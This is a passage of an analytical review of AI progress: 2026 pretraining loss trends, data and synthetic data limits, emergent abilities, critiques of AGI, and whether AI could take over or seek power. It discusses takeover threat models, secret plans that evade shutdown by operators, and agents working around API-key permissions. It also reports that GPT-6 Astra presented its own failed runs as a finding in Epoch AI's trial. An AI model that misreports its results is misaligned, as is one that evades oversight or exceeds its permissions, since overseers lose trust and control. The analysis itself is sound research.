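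OpenAI's figures, published in November 2026, don't follow this pattern. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, and measure how well each base model (the model after pretraining) predicts code from OpenAI's own codebase. The company had used this test internally for some time. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation about that model, called the codebase their best "held out" data, meaning data the model has not trained on. Public text makes a poor test because a model may have already memorised it.

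Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from few models. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

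Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5. OpenAI could already reach a lower loss by making a model bigger, but its next models returned to about the old level, so part of the plateau reflects which models OpenAI chose to build and release.

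On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published its own curve, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents as a response to OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared, but the shapes of their curves can be, with some caution.

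### Why OpenAI's loss began falling faster

One explanation for the break in the curve is that OpenAI had a backlog of research improvements. The forum user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply all the improvements that its researchers had meanwhile found by ordinary means.

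A jump in compute would have added to this. While pretraining stalled, OpenAI kept acquiring chips, so it had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written before the break, predicted that the first one-gigawatt data centres built for a single AI company would be finished in 2026, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, and outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three or four months. That leaves time for another, larger run, or several overlapping ones.

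AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest implications, because it could keep accelerating as the models improve. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that effect mostly in the future. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. Coding agents had presumably helped somewhat before then, but the loss curve alone can't show how much.

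Some of the acceleration could also be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. There are at least two ways it could happen:

- Recent models train on more code. If the test is also code, the loss will exaggerate how much they have improved in general. Ivanov checked this on models with downloadable weights, measuring their loss separately on code, web text and miscellaneous data. The three measures agreed closely, and the choice between them made little difference to his results.
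- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one generally fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If a token covers 10% more text, the loss per token rises by 10% for a model that is no better or worse. Without a correction, some of the progress in 2024 would disappear from the chart. This would make the early trend look too flat and the later acceleration too large, but it couldn't create the fall in 2026, because that came long after the switch.

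The backlog and the extra compute together seem to best explain the size of the break. They also explain its timing and why Anthropic, which had no comparable pause, had a weaker break. They explain less well why Anthropic's loss also began falling faster that year. A backlog runs out, so if it caused the break, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, whereas if AI is speeding up research, the loss should keep falling quickly through 2027. Raschka expects the big companies to keep investing in pretraining and thinks some of the gains will come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

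### Progress that the loss misses

OpenAI's models became more capable between 2023 and late 2025, although their loss improved very little. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. These appear to be scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. The best models have improved by about 16.6 ECI points a year, so the gap equals about sixteen months of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability substantially and left the loss almost unchanged.

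Ivanov's estimate for downloadable models is based on 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best downloadable models gained overall. The 6.9 points include the effects of all training and other changes after pretraining, such as better examples of good answers, longer chains of thought and reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone could account for less.

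The timing of past accelerations suggests that reinforcement learning matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three measures of capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Companies were then increasing both reinforcement learning and run-time compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the benefits of reinforcement learning are partly specific to the kinds of task that developers train on.

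A comparison of companies fits this account. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread the blogger nostalgebraist has continued since then, notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speedup to coding agents helping with AI research. Nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both speedups may be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year later.

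The gain could be one-time because reinforcement learning started small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's total training compute grows fivefold a year, and that reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% over two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold over the two years, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made this argument about METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete, and estimated that the rise in reinforcement learning's share would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. But the argument covers only compute, and developers may also find better tasks or learn to get more from each attempt.

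Two capability indexes, ECI and METR's own, show no break in 2026 to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Progress in this skill could have kept test scores rising while the loss was flat. If the skill contributed less in 2026, a faster fall in loss could have compensated, leaving the overall trend unchanged. For now, the sevenfold acceleration in the fall in loss is weak evidence of any acceleration in what models can do.

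### Whether the data will run out

The scaling law treats all tokens as equal, but the quality of the text also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of about 44.

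The 2019 training data contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and some used a separate model to predict which pages were worth training on.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4. They suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. They also think the recipes did more than their factor of 3.7 implies, because much research on model design went into making enormous training runs possible without breakdowns.

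The supply of text is a more basic limit. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues predicted in 2022 that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a less pessimistic 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The ten trillion tokens in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover only high-quality text, whereas Villalobos and colleagues include ordinary web pages and allow for using the same text several times.

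How soon the text runs out depends on how developers use it. At the 20 tokens per weight recommended in the Chinchilla paper, a model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion tokens. But companies often train a smaller model on many more tokens per weight, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. Patel and Han say leading models use up to 100 times the recommended amount. At that ratio, a model of Chinchilla's size would need 140 trillion tokens, nearly half of the estimated stock.

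The scaling law also gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of text would limit models. With 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the 2022 formula is about 0.036, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. More text of the same kind could lower the loss by at most that 0.036, or by about 0.011 with the 2024 constants. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so they are only indicative. Still, they suggest that by the time developers run out of public text, they will already have gained most of the benefit such text can give. Improving pretraining much beyond that point would require better data or better methods.

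*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues, 2023) found that training a model on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using fresh text. The benefit of further passes shrank quickly, and far beyond about sixteen it was close to nothing. This limits how strictly developers can filter their data. If they keep only the best text, the model has to see it dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

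### Data that models make for themselves

Synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, could ease the shortage, but it can also badly degrade the models trained on it. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. Unusual material disappeared first, and after several generations the output was nonsense. But they largely replaced the human text at each step, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and added the synthetic text to it, and the models did not collapse.

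Synthetic data can avoid causing model collapse without adding knowledge. A model that rewrites an encyclopedia may help its successor learn the contents, but it can't supply facts it never had. Synthetic data can add something new when its correctness can be checked independently. For example, a model might attempt a mathematical problem a thousand times and succeed twice. If a program can recognise the two correct solutions, they become training examples of a kind the model could rarely produce before.

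Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they regard its effect as a crucial open question. If it adds little, pretraining will lose its main source of improvement, because people can only filter a fixed body of text so many times. They have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to add little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel that much past work on data consisted of trying different mixtures and measuring the results, which AI systems could do themselves.

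Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check, so each scored attempt is new data and may carry information that is in no human text. But the model may learn very little from an attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, it may write 50,000 tokens and learn only whether the result was right. That result carries at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half of the time, and an average of about 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. This is one reason why reinforcement learning works best on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable. It is also why developers need a steady supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, which more compute alone does not produce.

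A shortage of text has not yet visibly slowed pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, the earliest year in which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of public text. The shortage could still be severe for skills that take years to score, such as running a company.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A smooth fall in loss could still produce sudden changes in what a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well, with little gradual improvement in between. For example, several models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size. They called such abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

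Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.99, the score rises from 11% to 35% and then 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became gradual improvements. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

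This explains the jumps well but offers limited reassurance about dangerous abilities, because success at real tasks is often all-or-nothing too. A break-in to a computer network may fail if any one step fails. With 50 independent steps, a system that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% of attempts, and one that gets each right 99% of the time succeeds in about 61%. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so their success rates will differ from these. Evaluators should measure progress on the individual steps, where they have a chance of anticipating the ability before it appears.

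### What the loss can't show about dangerous abilities

These problems became relevant to policy when Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set common limits. A company would not go past a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Loss has advantages for this purpose. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss can also keep falling after models get nearly everything right on old tests and those tests become useless.

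But loss is an average over all the text in the test, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw, and a new model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.00002, far too little to notice. A capable model can also have a high loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter, though it could be extremely capable in every other way.

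No one has a table that converts loss into particular abilities, either. When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Researchers can see what past models could do at a given loss, but a limit has to be set before the next model exists.

Loss is an even weaker guide to how a model will behave. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that loss can't be used to predict what an agent will do with an API key, a password that lets software use an online service. Two models could predict text equally well while one stays within the limits of its access and the other looks for ways around them. O’Shei would instead test models in isolated environments to see which tasks they complete and whether they stay within their permissions.

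A limit on loss would also push companies to improve their models in ways the limit doesn't cover. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warned in its reply to the proposal that companies would have a reason to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the delay to invent better training methods. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, freezing the loss would slow progress by about half at most. Models could still cross a threshold for dangerous hacking or deception while their loss stayed flat.

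## Can general intelligence come from more data at all?

Some critics think that no amount of data could give a machine general intelligence, but their arguments don't rule out a takeover. One critic argues that general intelligence doesn't exist. A group of cognitive scientists says it has proved that a machine couldn't learn to think like a person in any realistic amount of time, but the proof has a gap. Others point out that models need many more examples than people do, though models have started to learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. Even if general intelligence is out of reach, a system might take control without it. However, the best models still make odd mistakes on easy questions, and they are noticeably worse at work that is hard to score.

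### Mueller's objection to generality

Milton Mueller, in *The Myth of AGI*, which appeared in 2025 as *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, blames fears of an AI takeover on three connected fallacies:

- **Generality:** the belief that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence.
- **Anthropomorphism:** the belief that a machine would have goals of its own and a wish to survive.
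- **Omnipotence:** the belief that enough intelligence would bring almost unlimited power.

Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. His practical complaint is that fear of AGI distorts digital policy and distracts policymakers.

His case against generality begins with the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. Without one, researchers can't say whether scaling brings AGI closer. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported Greg Brockman as saying that AGI was here. A few weeks later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. Mollick's definition required AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs.

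Confusion about general intelligence makes "AGI by 2030" a poor forecast. But it doesn't affect forecasts of specific abilities, such as breaking into most company networks, and a takeover argument can be based on those instead.

Mueller also draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who regards intelligence as adaptation to a niche. On this view, intelligence is a mixture of broad and narrow abilities that mostly suit a creature's way of life, rather than a single quantity that a brain or a program can have more or less of. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, can find thousands of places where it buried seeds months earlier. No person could do that, but the bird is not exceptionally intelligent in other respects. Human intelligence likewise developed around human bodies and societies. If so, more data would fit a model better to its own niche of text and tests without making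 it generally intelligent.

Models have uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's capability scale, while the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering. If the scales for the two subjects are comparable, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores is only about four months of progress at the recent overall pace. A combined scale is useful only because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people for more than a century, which suggests that ability can be partly general even if nobody is good at everything.

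A niche can be wide. Humans have flown to the Moon, although no ancestor's survival depended on it. Developers set an AI model's niche by choosing what to train it on, and they have a commercial reason to include almost everything.

The most useful part of Mueller's objection is his argument that machines need a clear test of success to teach themselves. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, played Go against itself, and within days surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn reliably from millions of games because the rules of Go determine who won. No comparable rules determine whether a foreign policy or a company's strategy was right. The results may take years to arrive and depend on many other things, and nobody can replay the same situation millions of times.

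### Whether a takeover needs general intelligence

Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Such a system could be very bad at folding laundry or writing novels. The abilities might also be spread across several systems that worked together. A critic who shows that general intelligence is an illusion must therefore also show that at least one of the abilities needed for a takeover is out of reach.

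Some skills are easy to practise because success is easy to check. Hacking has nearly as clear a test of success as Go, since an attempt to exploit a flaw in a program either works or doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

Planning against people who resist is much harder to practise. A system could rehearse in a simulation, but its training would be only as good as the simulation's model of how governments, companies and millions of individuals react. It would have to apply skills learned on scored tasks to one that nobody has ever scored. For takeover, then, the most important part of Mueller's objection is about transfer, meaning how far training on tasks with a clear test of success improves performance on tasks without one.

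### The claimed proof that learning is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to have proved that nobody could produce such a machine by training it on data, because the training would use an astronomical amount of time and other resources.

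Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects pairs of situations and human behaviours. Each situation *s* and behaviour *b* is a string of ones and zeros, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves roughly as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they make it easier than real life in several ways:

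- The data contain no errors and come from the true distribution of human behaviour, written *D*.
- The engineer can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists, and it may be one that runs quickly.
- The engineer needs only a modest chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

The last condition has an exact form. If *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do there and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, the program must satisfy

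Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. Suppose each situation has two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, so a random guess succeeds half the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the program would need to be right just 50.01% of the time.

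To show that even this is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem provides examples (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a single bit, and guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can do this reliably, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large class of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.

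The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could have done so. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found something better than chance.
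5. This procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. The fast learning method therefore can't exist.

Problems of this type can become unmanageable very quickly. If the work doubled with every extra bit, a situation described in 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, would need around 10⁹⁰ steps, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys". They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also say building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast method for making and combining the pieces would solve the problem they have shown to be infeasible.

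### The gap in the proof

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof uses *D* in two ways. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof itself, *D* is any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Step 2 needs this broader meaning because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything a person would do. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail completely on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction.

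The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to contain objects and surfaces, not random dots. The distributions that the proof allows include the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which programmers design so that nobody can work out the inputs from them. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that ordinary human behaviour contains anything so hard to learn.

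Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to image classification. The mathematics stays the same if you replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no machine could feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but machines had learned to do so by 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

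Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key. Without the key, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the encrypted message, so the machine's failure wouldn't reveal anything interesting about AI. For more ordinary procedures, the training data may include people's intermediate steps or even a program that does the same thing, and either would make learning easier.

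A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. A method with a suitable bias can be very good at a particular problem, even though no method is best at every conceivable one. This is why networks designed for images learn efficiently from photographs. Perhaps no bias suits human behaviour well enough, but nobody has proved that.

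Guerzhoy's criticism is convincing. Without the faulty step, the theorem shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, and computer scientists have known similar results since the 1980s. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Children are another reason to doubt that human behaviour is infeasible to learn, since they learn it from the people around them within a few years. Evolution has prepared their brains for the job, but that preparation is an inductive bias, and developers can look for others.

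Even if the proof were sound, its relevance to takeover would be limited, because it concerns machines that behave like people. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and played some moves that experts found strange, but it still won. A system that broke into computer networks would be just as dangerous if its methods were nothing like a human's.

### How many examples a model needs

A more practical objection is that language models learn less efficiently than people. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, by one estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child's worth of text. Chinchilla was trained on roughly a trillion words, about 10,000 times as many, and newer models use far more. The Princeton psychologist Tania Lombrozo says in *Human Insights for Machine Smarts*, from the Association for Psychological Science, that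 people remain the most efficient learners for many tasks.

If models need so many examples, they should do badly wherever examples are scarce. That would be a serious handicap in a takeover attempt, because people would respond in ways that no training data had covered. Bennett objects to scaling partly for a similar reason.

Counting only words makes the comparison look worse for models than it is, since children also see, touch and move things. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that by age four, a child has taken in at least as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. People may also learn different things from richer experience. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) argues that realistic settings are necessary for understanding that generalises, and gives the example of people who made very different moral judgements about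 the same dilemma in virtual reality and in writing. However, visual data can't fully explain how children learn from fewer words than models, because blind children learn to talk and reason without it.

A better reply separates the data needed for the original training from the data needed to learn something afterwards. A company trains a model on the trillion words once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Humans also went through a long process of evolution, which the count of words a child hears leaves out. A trained model's ability to handle an unfamiliar situation depends on how much it can learn from a few new examples.

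The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this. The benchmark, published in March 2026, is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and how to win, and they score higher if they take few actions compared with people. At launch, humans could solve all the games, and the leading AI models scored below 1%.

| Model | Test set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
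|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Standard | Under 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Adapted | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figures are from ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The Claude Fable 5.2 score is from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The software company MindStudio explains that the adapted set-up used for GPT-6 Astra keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. This resembles how people use the model in OpenAI's products, but it makes it unfair to compare the model with others tested under the standard set-up.

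Even the standard scores are a huge change in eight months. They are strong evidence against the claim that models need vast numbers of examples for every new task, but they don't show that models can learn anything a person can. The games are small and have definite winning conditions, and developers may have trained their models on many similar games. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team sees the result as a real advance in interactive reasoning but not as proof of general intelligence. The model's weights also don't change while it plays, so it keeps what it has learned only as long as the surrounding software preserves its notes. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggests how much a model's performance can depend on that software.

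### Proofs of famous problems

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can go beyond their training data. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Both proofs are written so that a computer can check each step, and the community that maintains the checking software certified the Riemann proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

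The answers could not have been in the training data, because nobody knew them. The models had been trained on a lot of relevant mathematics, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. But human mathematicians also build on what they have read, and generations of them had failed to solve the problem.

The proofs also show why it matters little whether a system is a decoy in van Rooij and colleagues' sense, since a proof can be correct even if the system that found it thinks nothing like a mathematician.

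These results count less against Mueller's point about self-teaching than against the other objections. Mathematics, like Go, has a clear test of success, so he should expect rapid progress there. Other recent successes also involve fairly definite goals. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. In OpenAI's tests of ordinary computer use, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each. These abilities are already much broader than skill at a single game, but they can all be scored.

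### Mistakes on easy questions

The same models can fail at things that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests for such failures with questions that each require one simple skill, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and the mistake would look absurd to an ordinary person. They then expanded each question into a family of four, varying details such as the wording or the objects.

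Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested current models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy and also found consistent weaknesses.

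These failures fit Mitchell's idea of a niche well, because a person who could prove a famous theorem could easily count mugs. They fit less well with the predictions of van Rooij and colleagues, who expected careful tests to reveal that AI differs from people, as this exam does, but also expected errors that nobody could keep small. A success rate of 96% to 98%, on questions chosen because some model had failed them, is hard to reconcile with the second prediction. They could reply that the exam isn't hard enough, since they think anybody who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically, but that would make their prediction almost impossible to refute.

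Inconsistency limits a takeover more when a single failure can end the attempt. If, hypothetically, an agent had a one in a thousand chance of solving a mathematical problem, ten thousand independent attempts would almost certainly produce a solution, and the failures would only use up compute. But in a long secret plan, small error rates compound, and one visible mistake could lead the system's operators to shut it down. The proofs of 2026 are therefore better evidence about dangers that allow many failed attempts, such as searching for software flaws, than about long secret plans.

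### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Ordinary professional work is a better test of transfer than theorems or mugs, because much of it has no simple right answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards used for employees. In October, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone. All of those two models' work would have needed revision or been unusable, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

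In one of the more revealing mistakes, GPT-6 Astra gave other AI models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A human researcher might make the same mistake in the set-up, but a good one would be suspicious of the result.

The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Mueller's point about self-teaching predicts this pattern, which persisted in newer models. In a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred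 their own work to better work by people, which would make it harder for them to improve by grading themselves.

But the range of work that models can do is growing. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. In Hong's November results, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Evidently, there was a large difference in the quality of their work that computer-marked tests did not measure.

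Hong and colleagues could measure that difference only by listing what good work requires and having people check for it. Developers can turn such a checklist into a reward for reinforcement learning. Mueller is right that a machine needs some test of success to teach itself, but people can write such tests for much more than games and mathematics. Tests of judgement will be slower and less reliable than tests of proofs.

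## Is it a mistake to expect a machine to have goals and seek power?

A machine can have goals in the sense that takeover arguments need, because it can steadily steer towards some outcome. But it is a mistake to infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will seek power. The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking describe agents with random goals, and training doesn't produce goals at random. Critics who say that people are projecting human motives onto machines have exposed gaps in the takeover argument that only evidence about trained systems can fill, but they haven't shown that a takeover is impossible.

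### The anthropomorphism objection

Mueller counts anthropomorphism among the fallacies in takeover arguments. In Mueller's view, machines are not alive, have no preferences and pursue only what people specify, so anyone who fears that a machine will want to survive or rule is wrongly treating a tool as a living thing.

The objection is stronger because AI models did not evolve to survive, as animals did. Animals try to stay alive because they descend from animals that did, and an animal that stops finding food soon dies. A model's weights stay on a disk whether or not the model does anything, and developers did not breed models by selecting the ones that feared deletion. If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it may only be imitating the people and fictional robots in its training data.

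In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails, manage money and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. Most technology performs tasks without having desires, except in a loose, metaphorical sense. He considers this a fair worry but sets it aside to examine a later step in the argument.

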